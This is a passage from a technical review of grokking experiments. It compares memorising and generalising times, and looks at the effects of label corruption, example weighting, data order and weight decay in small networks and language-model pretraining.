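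A network of width 8 with 3,000 equations showed progression in some runs. Progression can look like grokking because test accuracy stays near zero for a while and then climbs. But training accuracy is still well short of 100% when the climb starts, and the weight norm rises during the climb, whereas it fell in the grokking runs. According to Huang and colleagues, a network in progression still has a large training error that it can lower only by learning the rule, while a network that groks already has a tiny training error and changes because the rule can be implemented with smaller weights.

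Limiting a network's capacity doesn't always help it generalise. With only 2,600 equations, test accuracy rose with width at first, dropped to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. Networks in that range had just enough capacity to memorise the equations, and too little data for the rule to be the more efficient solution. Test accuracy didn't drop this way with 4,000 or 5,000 equations.

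### Memorising time against generalising time

On this map, any network with enough room to memorise its data does so before it generalises. Song and Ye found that this is wrong. Networks with capacities well above the size of their dataset still generalised immediately. Song and Ye argue that what matters is which solution the network reaches sooner, so they measured two times for each size of network:

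1. **Memorising time** is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data that hold as many bits as the division task's training answers.
2. **Generalising time** is the number of epochs the same kind of network takes to reach 99% test accuracy on modular division.

The main experiments covered the ten primes from 97 to 139, with half of each table used for training and ten random seeds per setting. The networks were trained with AdamW at λ = 1 for up to 5,000 epochs. Three regimes appeared as the networks got larger. The smallest networks underfitted, with low training and test accuracy. Mid-sized networks generalised immediately, taking less time to generalise than to memorise. The largest memorised faster than they generalised, and these grokked.

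Memorising time depended almost entirely on f, the share of a network's capacity that the dataset would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.1f}$$

For p = 113, with its 43,300 bits, the formula gives:

| Share of capacity f | Parameters | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 276,000 | 111 |
| 0.3 | 184,000 | 340 |
| 0.4 | 138,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 3,100 |

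A network with twice the capacity it needs (f = 0.5) takes thousands of epochs to memorise the data. The true time is longer than the fit behind this estimate suggests, because the fit leaves out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. Two networks at f = 0.49 needed 10,400 and 11,700 epochs when Song and Ye trained them for longer. Song and Ye's separate formula for generalising time gives only about 240 epochs at f = 0.5, so such a network learns the rule long before it could have memorised the answers.

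Song and Ye suggest that memorising slows down so sharply because the examples interfere with each other. An update that corrects one answer disturbs others that use the same weights. Suppose each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move. After n examples, the part of an update that survives is about

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{P}\right)^n \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If progress is proportional to what survives, memorising time grows exponentially with the amount of data per parameter. Setting c to one less than the number of possible answers gives an exponent of about 13f at p = 113, close to the measured exponent. But that value of c was chosen after seeing the data, and nobody has measured how many directions a stored example blocks in a transformer.

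### How well the crossing predicts grokking

For each prime, Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two times cross with the smallest size at which all ten seeds had a delay. Across the ten primes, these sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing size also predicted the start of grokking better than capacity alone did, but it was consistently too high, typically by 48%.

The networks may start to grok below the crossing because they don't have to memorise everything. At p = 113, all ten runs with about 138,000 parameters had a delay. According to the formula, a network that size needs around 1,000 epochs to memorise random answers, yet it generalises in about 190, after it has already fitted its training data. That is too few epochs to store all the answers separately, so a partly learned rule presumably supplied many of them.

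The delays were also very short. Song and Ye count a delay of a single epoch as grokking, and the shortest in the network with 138,000 parameters was two epochs. They followed one larger network in detail, with 554,000 parameters, which fitted its training data around epoch 55 and generalised around epoch 95. At 13 steps per epoch, that delay is roughly 520 steps, which would count as immediate generalisation under the 1,000-step rule in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. The experiments are therefore better evidence about when test accuracy starts to lag behind training accuracy than about delays as long as those Power and colleagues reported.

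The position of the crossing also depends on how the times are measured. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy with dropout on. With dropout off, memorising times were two to fourteen times shorter, which would have moved the crossing to smaller networks.

### A dataset too large for any network to grok

Larger networks both memorise and generalise faster. On a small table there is a range of sizes in which memorising wins. On a larger table that range should narrow, and Song and Ye used their fitted formulas to work out where it disappears. For this they used

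$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f}$$

with b ≈ 1.11 and, fitted to a different range of network sizes from the formula above, γ ≈ 15.5. Setting the two times equal and writing x for γf gives

$$x - b\ln x = R(p)$$

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side is smallest at x = b, where it is about 0.99. R(p) falls as p grows, because a larger table has more answers to store. Once it drops below 0.99 the equation has no solution, and memorising is slower than generalising at every network size. This happens at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

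Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. Beyond the predicted limit, three network sizes still grokked in all ten runs at p = 173, as did one at 181 and one at 191. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in every run. The range of sizes that grokked consistently narrowed as p grew, so the predicted general trend was right.

The exact limit means less than it seems, because single runs still had delays at p = 197, including eight out of ten at one network size, though the delays lasted only a few epochs. A test that requires every run to show a delay also becomes harder to pass as researchers add runs. When Song and Ye measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the times still crossed at all six, although the formulas predict that they shouldn't.

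A more direct test kept p at 197 and changed only the share of the table used for training:

| Share of the table | Bits to memorise | Smallest network that grokked in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 147,000 | None found |
| 40% | 118,000 | 760,000 parameters |
| 30% | 88,000 | 210,000 parameters |
| 25% | 74,000 | 110,000 parameters |

The rule is the same in every row, but the delay returns as the amount to memorise shrinks. Smaller training sets also make the rule slower to learn, so faster memorising may only partly explain the delay.

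In Song and Ye's experiments, stronger weight decay made memorising time grow more steeply with f and shortened generalising time. Both changes favour immediate generalisation. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, generalising time was proportional to λ^(−0.51), so ten times as much decay made it about 3.2 times shorter. For the same increase, the drift account predicts a tenfold change in the delay.

The normalising layers in these transformers may explain the weaker effect. When Song and Ye trained simpler networks on modular subtraction, the delay was proportional to λ^(−1.04) without normalisation and λ^(−0.46) with normalisation throughout. The exponent without normalisation is almost exactly what the drift account predicts, and the difference between the two fits the evidence that weight size matters less when a network rescales its own values.

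### Wrong answers in the training data

In all these experiments, the hard-to-memorise answers follow from a rule. To see whether difficulty helps without a rule, researchers can add data that a network can only memorise. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by replacing some of the training answers in modular addition with random ones.

Their main network was an MLP with 500 hidden units that learned addition modulo 97 from half the table. It used squared error and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. With 35% of the answers corrupted, the result depended on weight decay:

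| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Corrupted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Dropped |
| 20 | Collapses to chance | Collapses to chance | – |

Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorised the corrupted examples. With weight decay, it first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training and the test data. It then began to give the true sums for the corrupted examples instead of the answers it had been trained on, so training accuracy fell from 100% towards 65%, the share of training answers that were uncorrupted. With weight decay at λ = 20, the network also learned the rule, but its weights then shrank towards zero and it lost everything it had learned.

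The linear model with 100 private weights and one shared weight shows why this happens. Suppose one of the 100 examples has a target of −1 instead of 1. The shared weight stays close to 1, so the private weight of that example has to supply about −2. With a loss of half the squared error and an L2 penalty, it settles at −2/(1 + λ), and the output on the corrupted example is about

$$1 - \frac{2}{1+\lambda}$$

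At λ = 0.1 the output is about −0.8, so the model has memorised the wrong answer. Above λ = 1 the output is positive, and the model follows the rule. Memorising the exception lowers the loss on only one example, and when weight decay is strong enough, the penalty on the extra weight needed is larger than that reduction.

Doshi and colleagues also found the two solutions inside the network. The weights of units that help compute the rule form regular waves, as in the rotation algorithm. When the researchers deleted the units with the least regular weights, the network stopped giving the corrupted answers it had memorised but still did well on new equations. When they deleted the most regular units first, it stopped following the rule but still gave the memorised answers. So in this network, the memorising and generalising circuits used largely different units, as the model of Varma and colleagues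 assumes. Weight decay left fewer of the memorising units.

These results don't show that wrong answers help a network grok. When the share of corrupted answers was high enough, networks only memorised. They could still generalise with a larger share if they had more weight decay or trained on more of the table.

The results also depend on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the network needed much more regularisation to generalise from corrupted data, and it stopped fitting the corrupted examples only in a narrow range of λ. This is probably because the cross-entropy loss on a wrong label keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in the rule's answer. If the logit for that answer is 10 higher than the logit for the wrong label, the loss on the corrupted example is at least 10, so training still pushes the network strongly towards memorising it.

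### A second task with random answers

Huang and colleagues left the addition data intact and trained transformers on 3,000 addition equations together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction equations whose answers were random. A one-layer network of width 64 grokked when trained on the addition equations alone. With the subtraction equations added, test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger.

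Huang and colleagues argue that the random task keeps the network memorising because that task has no rule to learn, so only a very large network has enough spare parameters to learn the addition rule as well. In support, they split the middle part of each layer into halves, one for each task, and much smaller networks then learned addition.

Lack of storage can't be the whole reason. Even 6,000 random answers hold only about 41,000 bits, which would fill about 52,000 parameters at Song and Ye's rate. A network 1,570 times larger has far more room. The number of random answers also made little difference to the size at which networks began to generalise, although doubling it doubles the storage needed. The experiment with divided layers suggests that two tasks interfere with each other when they share weights.

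It is less clear why random answers did so much more damage here than in Doshi and colleagues' networks. The amount of clean data was similar, with 3,000 equations here and about 3,060 in Doshi and colleagues' experiments. But 3,000 is close to the critical dataset size for addition modulo 113 at width 64, so Huang and colleagues' network could only just grok even without random answers. It was also trained with cross-entropy, which Doshi and colleagues found to be more sensitive to random answers. Huang and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the best result, so the typical network probably did even worse.

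### Costly to store but derivable from a rule

Counting bits separates the two kinds of difficulty. Let D be the bits in answers that follow from the rule, U the bits in answers that don't, and R the bits needed for the rule itself. A network that memorises everything stores D + U. One that learns the rule and stores the exceptions needs R + U. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{D+U}{R+U}$$

Adding derivable answers raises D, and the ratio grows without limit, as it did in the count for inferred facts. Adding underivable answers raises U in both the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio towards 1. In Doshi and colleagues' training set, with 35% of the answers corrupted, memorising everything takes at most 2.9 times as many bits as the rule with its exceptions, however few bits the rule takes. Without corruption, the ratio has no such limit.

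This count explains why random answers don't help, but not why they did so much harm in Huang and colleagues' networks. The rule saves D − R bits whatever the value of U, so the harm must come from something else, such as interference between tasks.

Atomic facts are an exception. They cannot be derived but, unlike random labels, they are needed to apply the rule, and adding them helped Ye and colleagues' network to generalise.

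So hard-to-memorise data favours generalising when the difficulty comes from storing answers that the network could derive instead. Whether this difficulty also produces a delay depends on how quickly the network can memorise. At a ratio of 18, Wang and colleagues' network had plenty of capacity to memorise, but it still generalised first. Adding derivable examples can make a network that only memorised start to grok, but adding even more removes the delay.

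## Does repeating chosen examples work as well as adding new ones?

Repeating chosen examples probably doesn't work as well as adding new ones, at least on tasks where networks grok. Wang and colleagues raised φ by adding distinct inferred facts, but "oversampling" usually means showing a network the same examples more often. A network that memorises has to store another answer for each new example, but not for a repeated one.

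More distinct examples usually shorten the grokking delay. Manir and Rupa kept their training set small because larger ones removed the delay. For arithmetic modulo 139, *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) reports that the time to grok fell exponentially as the training set grew, although one of the paper's training methods showed no clear pattern.

### Unequal weights in modular addition

In *Zipfian grokking* (2026), Jasper Gilley kept the training set for addition modulo 97 fixed and weighted its examples unequally. The weights followed Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in a language. The example ranked r had a weight proportional to $1/r^s$, so a larger s concentrated training on fewer examples.

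The effective sample size measures this concentration. If $p_i$ is example i's share of the total weight, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

With n equal shares this gives n, and if one example has all the weight it gives 1. Gilley reports an effective sample size of 2,822 at exponent 0, which is 30% of the table, and about 5.5 at exponent 1.5. The same formula fills in the values between:

| Exponent s | Effective sample size | Share of weight on the top ten examples |
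|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,822 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1,289 | 5% |
| 1 | 44 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 77% |

Weighting examples unequally delayed grokking and made it less stable. The network repeatedly learned the rule and then lost it. When Gilley switched to unequal weights after a network had already grokked, its test accuracy collapsed. This resembles Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, except that every example stayed in Gilley's training set.

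Gilley explains the collapse as a loss of stability. A memorised answer grows when its gradient strengthens it faster than weight decay shrinks it. Giving an example more weight increases its gradient, so a λ that suppresses memorising when all examples are weighted equally can be too small for the examples with more weight.

The linear model with private and shared weights shows how this works. Suppose the output on example i is $m_i + g/5$, the version in which memorising and the rule are equally efficient at 25 examples. If the loss is the weighted average of half the squared errors, the private weights settle where the two forces balance:

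$$p_i\,(1 - m_i - g/5) = \lambda m_i$$

Solving for all the weights together gives the output on a new example:

$$\frac{g}{5} = \frac{K}{K+25}, \qquad K = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_i+\lambda}$$

K is a count of examples in which each one contributes nearly 1 if its share is much larger than λ, and almost nothing if its share is much smaller. For 100 examples, it gives these results:

| λ | K, equal weights | Output on a new example | K, exponent 1.5 | Output on a new example |
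|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.80 | 92 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 0.78 | 58 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.45 |

An example adds at most 1 to K, however often training repeats it, whereas a new example adds to the count. Equal weights always give the largest K, because each extra bit of weight on an example adds less to K than the one before. In this model, repeating chosen examples therefore makes the solution rely less on the rule.

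The table also shows that effective sample size alone doesn't predict how much harm unequal weights do. It is 4.8 in all three rows with exponent 1.5, but the weights do almost no harm when λ is very small. The model describes only where training ends, not how long it takes, and it treats all examples as equally hard to memorise.

Gilley's experiment is similarly limited. It used one small network, and at high exponents the favoured examples were so few that memorising them was easy. That is almost the opposite of oversampling a large group of hard-to-memorise examples. Milder oversampling would also reduce the effective sample size much less. Doubling the weight of half the 2,822 examples, for instance, only reduces it to about 2,540.

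### Which examples the training set contains

Several experiments that seem to concern oversampling change which examples a network trains on, rather than how often it sees each one. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing training equations in modular arithmetic: at random, by spreading the number pairs evenly between the training and test sets, and by favouring some numbers over others. Networks trained on the skewed selection fitted their training data but did not generalise. The even selection led to faster generalisation than the random one with batches of 64 or 128 equations, but the advantage faded with larger batches.

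They point to the table that stores a list of weights, called an embedding, for each symbol. The loss changes a symbol's embedding only when the symbol appears in a batch, while weight decay shrinks the embedding at every step. For plain gradient descent, the average change in embedding $e_i$ is

$$-\eta\lambda e_i - \eta p_i \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that symbol i appears in the batch. As in the linear model, what matters is how often training uses something compared with how quickly weight decay erodes it. Rare symbols could therefore need either more frequent training or weaker decay. But the skewed training sets also lacked many combinations of symbols, and repeating the equations already in them would not have supplied those.

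Which combinations are missing can matter more than the number of examples. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed a block from the addition table modulo 97 and drew the training set from 30% of what was left, with λ = 1. The test set included the removed block.

| Block removed | Approximate number of training equations | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 0 to 30 | 2,530 | 99% |
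| Both numbers from 0 to 60 | 1,710 | 57% |
| First number from 0 to 40 | 1,630 | 90% |
| First number from 0 to 67 | 840 | 8% |

The middle two rows have nearly the same number of training equations, but their accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. Mirror pairs probably explain much of the difference. When the training set leaves out sums whose first number is 40 or less, the network can still train on 70 + 20, which helps it with 20 + 70. When the training set leaves out every pair of numbers up to 60, the mirror image of each missing sum is missing too.

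In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) studied rare kinds of examples more directly. They generated points in four classes, each made up of two equally distant clusters, or subclasses. They then reduced the number of training points from one subclass in each class, while keeping the total number of training points the same. The test set contained all the subclasses.

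When a subclass was missing, test accuracy got stuck well below training accuracy. When a few of its examples were restored, the network generalised, but only after fitting the training data. In the paper's text, the rare subclasses in this result are 1% of the size of the others, but the runs plotted for this comparison used 20%. In a training set of 2,000 points, 1% means about 5 examples from each rare subclass and 495 from each common one, while 20% means 84 and 416. Separate runs with 4,000 and 5,000 points also showed late generalisation with more extreme imbalances.

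So adding a few new examples of a missing kind can determine whether a network eventually generalises. Carvalho and colleagues varied the number of distinct points in each subclass, so their results don't show that repeating those examples would help further. Balanced training sets also produced grokking, most strongly when they were small, so imbalance wasn't necessary. In a second dataset, where the subclasses within a class were close together, networks generalised late even when some subclasses were missing, although their test accuracy started high.

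Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the late rise came when weight decay moved the network towards a sparser internal representation. They think a mismatch between training and test data causes grokking, and that regularisation strengthens it. The reported runs can't separate these influences, because they all used λ = 0.0001 and starting weights eight times the usual size. In *Omnigrok*, large starting weights were enough to delay generalisation on ordinary images, with no deliberate imbalance.

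### When repetition helps

Repetition can help a lot when a network has more data than it can learn from in the time available. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder when the product is divided by 67. Every network in the table below processed 600 million examples, counting repeats, so networks with fewer distinct examples trained on each one more times.

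| Distinct examples | Average times each was shown | Runs that reached 99% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 0 of 30 |

Networks trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted, while those trained on 100 million or more didn't learn the task within the training budget. When Charton and Kempe more than tripled that budget to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none with unlimited examples did.

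On a second task, finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, they then repeated only part of the data. They drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000, each of which the network saw about 3,000 times, and generated the rest afresh. The network got an average of 67 of the first 100 GCDs right, compared with 25 when all the examples were fresh.

These networks did not grok. Charton and Kempe saw no delay between fitting and generalising, and even their smallest training sets had a million examples, compared with a few thousand in most grokking experiments. Their results show that repetition can make generalisation more likely within a fixed budget, which is the first meaning of Branwen's "odds", but not that it produces late generalisation or shortens a grokking delay.

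Repetition itself may not be what helps. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a task with inputs of twenty values, each 1 or −1, where the answer is the product of six of them. They compared training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs with training on a random 16,384. Every step used the whole training set, so each network saw every one of its examples once per step. The network with the smaller set converged in about 1,500 steps, while the other needed more than 2,000. Each step on the smaller set also took less computation, so the total was about a hundred times smaller.

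They trace the speed-up to chance patterns in the smaller set. Across all possible inputs, the average product of the answer and any single input value is zero. In a random sample of N examples, it is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ away from zero, or about 0.008 for 16,384 examples. Similar chance patterns make the output layer grow faster early in training, which strengthens the updates to the earlier layer that must find the six relevant values.

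Two further experiments support this explanation. Training first on a small set with random answers gave a similar speed-up on the real task. This is consistent with the harm that corrupted answers do in grokking experiments, because here the random answers were removed after the first phase. Adjusting the starting size or learning rate of each layer also reduced the advantage of the smaller set, and sometimes removed it. So the benefit depended little on which facts the network practised.

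New examples don't always speed up learning either. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), transformers learned to fill in tables of scores that compare two short DNA sequences. They generalised in the fewest steps with an intermediate number of distinct examples, and took longer with more. On three-digit multiplication, extra examples helped at first and then made little difference.

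To study why, So and colleagues used a rule that turns a row of 1s and 0s into a new row. Each new cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. When 1s and 0s are equally common, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the new cell. If 60% of the cells are 1s, a new cell with one neighbour known to be 0 has a 60% chance of being 1, which gives the network a partial clue to learn from. Networks trained on data deliberately biased in this way generalised sooner to unbiased test data.

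An uneven training set can therefore help when it makes a rule easier to discover. This mechanism doesn't require the favoured examples to be hard to memorise. It also differs from the case where memorising is already easy and extra weight on a few examples makes it even easier.

### The order of the examples

Repeated examples also change the order in which a network sees its data, and order can matter by itself. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained transformers on 300,000 sums modulo 9,973, about 0.3% of the addition table. Every network saw the same sums once per epoch, with a weight decay of λ = 0.1. Only the order differed:

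| Order of the training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted in a regular pattern by the first number, the same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487 |
| One random order, the same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | Did not fit the training data |

Order matters because each update changes the weights from which the next one starts. If batch B follows batch A under plain gradient descent, the gradient for B becomes approximately

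$$\nabla L_B - \eta H_B \nabla L_A$$

where $H_B$ describes how the loss on B curves. The second term depends on which batch came before. LeDoux argues that reshuffling makes these terms largely cancel over time, while a fixed order lets them add up.

If grokking is defined as late generalisation, fixed orders did not remove the grokking delay, although LeDoux also argues that they do. In the first run in the table, training accuracy reached 90% by about epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. At roughly 1,170 steps per epoch, test accuracy reached 99.5% about 400,000 steps after training accuracy reached 90%. LeDoux's analysis suggests that the network was building the rule throughout this period, which would make the delay different in kind from one in which the network relies on memorised answers.

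Networks trained in a fixed random order generalised within 700 epochs with all six starting seeds, and those trained in the regular pattern did so with five of six. But LeDoux ran the reshuffled version with only one seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On addition modulo 97 with 26.5% of the table, networks trained on reshuffled examples generalised too, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster, again with one seed. Order may matter most when a network has barely enough data to find the rule.

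An experiment on repetition could therefore give misleading results if it also changes how the examples are arranged. Charton and Kempe found a related effect when they trained networks on a repeated set and a fresh set. The networks learned only when each batch mixed examples from both sets.

### The missing direct test

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of the claim, which would train a network on a task that groks and oversample the examples it finds hardest to memorise. The methods for such a test already exist. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) describes hard-example mining, which finds the examples with the highest loss and adds them to later batches. Examples with higher loss tend to produce larger updates, so this can speed up ordinary training. Another way to measure difficulty is to count what *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) calls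 forgetting events, in which a network gets an example wrong after previously getting it right.

The nearest existing evidence comes from Charton and Kempe's GCD task. Instead of repeating random examples, they tried repeating examples of particular kinds. They tested four combinations of how many examples to repeat and how often to draw them. The table gives the average over these four:

| Repeated examples | GCDs correct, out of 100 |
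|---|---|
| Random | 64 |
| More small numbers and more rare answers | 68 |
| Only numbers up to 1,000 | 64 |
| Only GCDs from 1 to 10 | 60 |
| Every GCD except 1 | 61 |
| Every GCD except 1 to 5 | 62 |
| Every GCD equally often | 52 |

Two random numbers have a GCD of 1 about 61% of the time, so repeating only pairs with other GCDs gives the networks much more practice on rarer answers, but it did no better than random repetition. The best selection gained four points on average but did worse than random repetition in one of the four combinations. Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing which examples to repeat has at best a marginal effect. However, a rare answer isn't necessarily hard to memorise, and these networks did not grok.

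Adding easy examples may sometimes work better than emphasising hard ones. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add sixteen numbers modulo 257. With ordinary random training data, only 1.3% of answers were off by 0.5% of the modulus or less. When the researchers included more sums in which many of the numbers were zero, and changed the loss, this rose to 99.8%. The networks learned sums with few non-zero numbers first and those with more later. The added sums were new examples rather than repeats, and the networks showed no grokking.

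Hard examples are difficult to select well on a task that groks. Early in training, the losses are a poor measure of difficulty because the network has learned so little. Once it has fitted its training data, all the losses are tiny. If some training answers are wrong, the hardest examples to fit may be those that contradict the rule, and repeating them would strengthen the memorising solution.

Modular addition is also an awkward task for this question, because no sum is inherently much harder than another. The numbers are represented by arbitrary symbols, and shifting them all leaves the rule unchanged. Differences in difficulty come mainly from the random starting weights and from which other sums are in the training set. Two-hop facts would be more suitable, because some atomic facts appear in far fewer inferences than others.

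A direct test could identify the hardest tenth of the training examples in a trial run, for instance by counting forgetting events, and then compare four ways of training:

- **Equal.** The network sees every example equally often.
- **Hard repeats.** Half of all the examples shown come from the hardest tenth.
- **Random repeats.** Half come from a random tenth instead.
- **New examples.** The extra showings go to new examples of the same kind as the hardest tenth.

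The first three runs must have the same distinct examples, because adding new ones can shorten the delay by itself. All four need the same number of steps and the same λ, since both affect whether a network generalises in time. The learning rate, batch size and shuffling method should match too. Both kinds of repetition would then have the same effective sample size, 36% of the number of distinct examples, so any difference between them would come from the choice of examples to repeat.

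The results should report the share of runs that generalise separately from the length of the delay. If hard repeats did better than random repeats but worse than equal weights, difficulty would matter, but oversampling would still be a mistake. Oversampling in the usual sense would improve the odds of grokking only if hard repeats beat equal weights. To work as well as adding data, hard repeats would also have to match the run with new examples.

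## Do weight decay and implied facts have the same effect in language models?

Weight decay helps language models generalise when they train repeatedly on limited text, but there is no good evidence that it makes them grok. There is less evidence on implied facts, and most of it comes from one small study.

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), differs from the grokking experiments in several ways. The model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, whereas Wang and colleagues' network was trained on each fact more than a thousand times before it generalised at φ = 7.2.

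A language model also rarely has room to store its training text. The Chinchilla ratio, a common rule of thumb, is 20 training tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which at that ratio is 0.18 bits per token. A small language model typically needs more than 4 bits to encode each token of ordinary text.

Pretraining text also follows a huge number of rules, from spelling to arithmetic, and a model can learn them at different times. A late jump in accuracy on one rule would hardly change the average loss.

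In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen argues that grokking a full-size model would take far too much compute. Enough passes through the data could probably bring a model like GPT-3 to zero training error, but it would then have to train well past that point, and even tiny networks on toy data can take hours to grok. This is a good argument against grokking an entire training set, but a model might still grok a single rule whose examples appear often enough for it to fit them early.

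### Weight decay when text is seen once

A model that sees every piece of text only once has little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text. Even without weight decay, the losses on training text and unseen text were almost the same. Yet the models trained with weight decay (λ = 0.1 or 0.3) finished with a slightly lower training loss than the model trained without it.

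The researchers explain this through the learning rate. Because Adam rescales each correction, they approximate it with an update that uses only the gradient's sign. After one step, the new direction of the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} - \frac{\eta}{(1-\eta\lambda)\|\theta\|}\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)$$

A step of a given size changes the direction of the weight vector more when the vector's norm is smaller. Weight decay therefore raises the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|\theta\|$, by keeping the norm down.

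To test this, they trained models without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. In 32-bit precision, the loss curves matched throughout training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format standard for language models, the runs without decay broke down partway through. Weight decay therefore also helped by keeping low-precision training stable.

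By contrast, this effect was too weak to explain the grokking delay in Truong and colleagues' small networks, so weight decay can help in the two settings for different reasons.

The best strength also depends on how long training lasts. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on 20 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss on held-out text when λ was between 0.5 and 1.0, above the usual 0.1. For one model with a billion parameters, the best λ was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter but 0.1 at 140. If the learning rates are similar, training for seven times as long with a sixth of the decay shrinks the weights by roughly the same total amount. The best strength may depend on this total, although the researchers tried only three strengths in the longer runs.

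Han and colleagues then trained their models further on specific tasks (fine-tuning). Stronger decay during pretraining generally led to better results, sometimes even when it had worsened the pretraining loss. On reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 for the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the one trained on 140. This shows that weight decay can make a model better at learning new material. The improvement came from further training on new tasks, so it isn't evidence of grokking.

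### Weight decay when limited text is repeated

Training repeatedly on a small amount of text is closer to the grokking experiments, because the model sees the same examples again and can memorise them more easily. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used only 200 million tokens in their main experiments. With λ = 0.1, too many passes through the data or too many parameters raised the loss on held-out text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

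They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size:

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best number of passes | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models always did better. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest model can store about 25 bits per token, easily enough to memorise the text. It makes sense that models with this much spare capacity need stronger decay.

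The drift account suggests another reason why λ = 0.1 is too weak. With the reported batch size, eight passes take only about 6,100 steps, during which the learning rate falls from 0.001 to zero. At λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 26% over the run, so the slow phase would barely begin. At λ = 3.2, it would shrink a weight by a factor of about 17,000.

But the runs did not show a grokking delay. With strong decay, the losses on training and held-out text fell together, slowly at first and then rapidly near the end. A more likely explanation for the late drop, from D'Angelo and colleagues, is that a high effective learning rate makes the updates noisy, which keeps the loss high until the learning rate falls.

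Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how much weight decay reduces the harm from repetition. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, the loss on held-out text is the loss expected if every repeated token were new, plus a penalty:

$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

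Here R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The coefficient P measures how badly the models overfit. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, so thirteen extra passes at λ = 1.0 did roughly as much harm as four at λ = 0.1.

The formula underestimates the damage from high repetition. In a more detailed version that fits the data better, each extra pass does more harm than the last. This version also predicts that, with enough computing power, larger models trained for fewer passes do better. With 250 million distinct tokens, for example, a 700-million-parameter model trained for five passes did better than a 280-million-parameter model trained for twelve.

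*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) got better results by dividing the text into new sequences on each pass, using one embedding table for both input and output, and applying weight decay to that table. The new sequences make the repeats less exact. Batch size also had a large effect, so an experiment that varies only λ may not find the best result for repeated text.

These studies support the claim that weight decay improves generalisation from repeated text. They don't measure whether a model first memorises a rule's examples and only later learns the rule.

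### Branwen's training proposal

Branwen thinks ordinary grokking would cost too much, so he proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of text. He would filter the text heavily for quality, remove duplicates and make it as varied as possible, so that memorising would help less.

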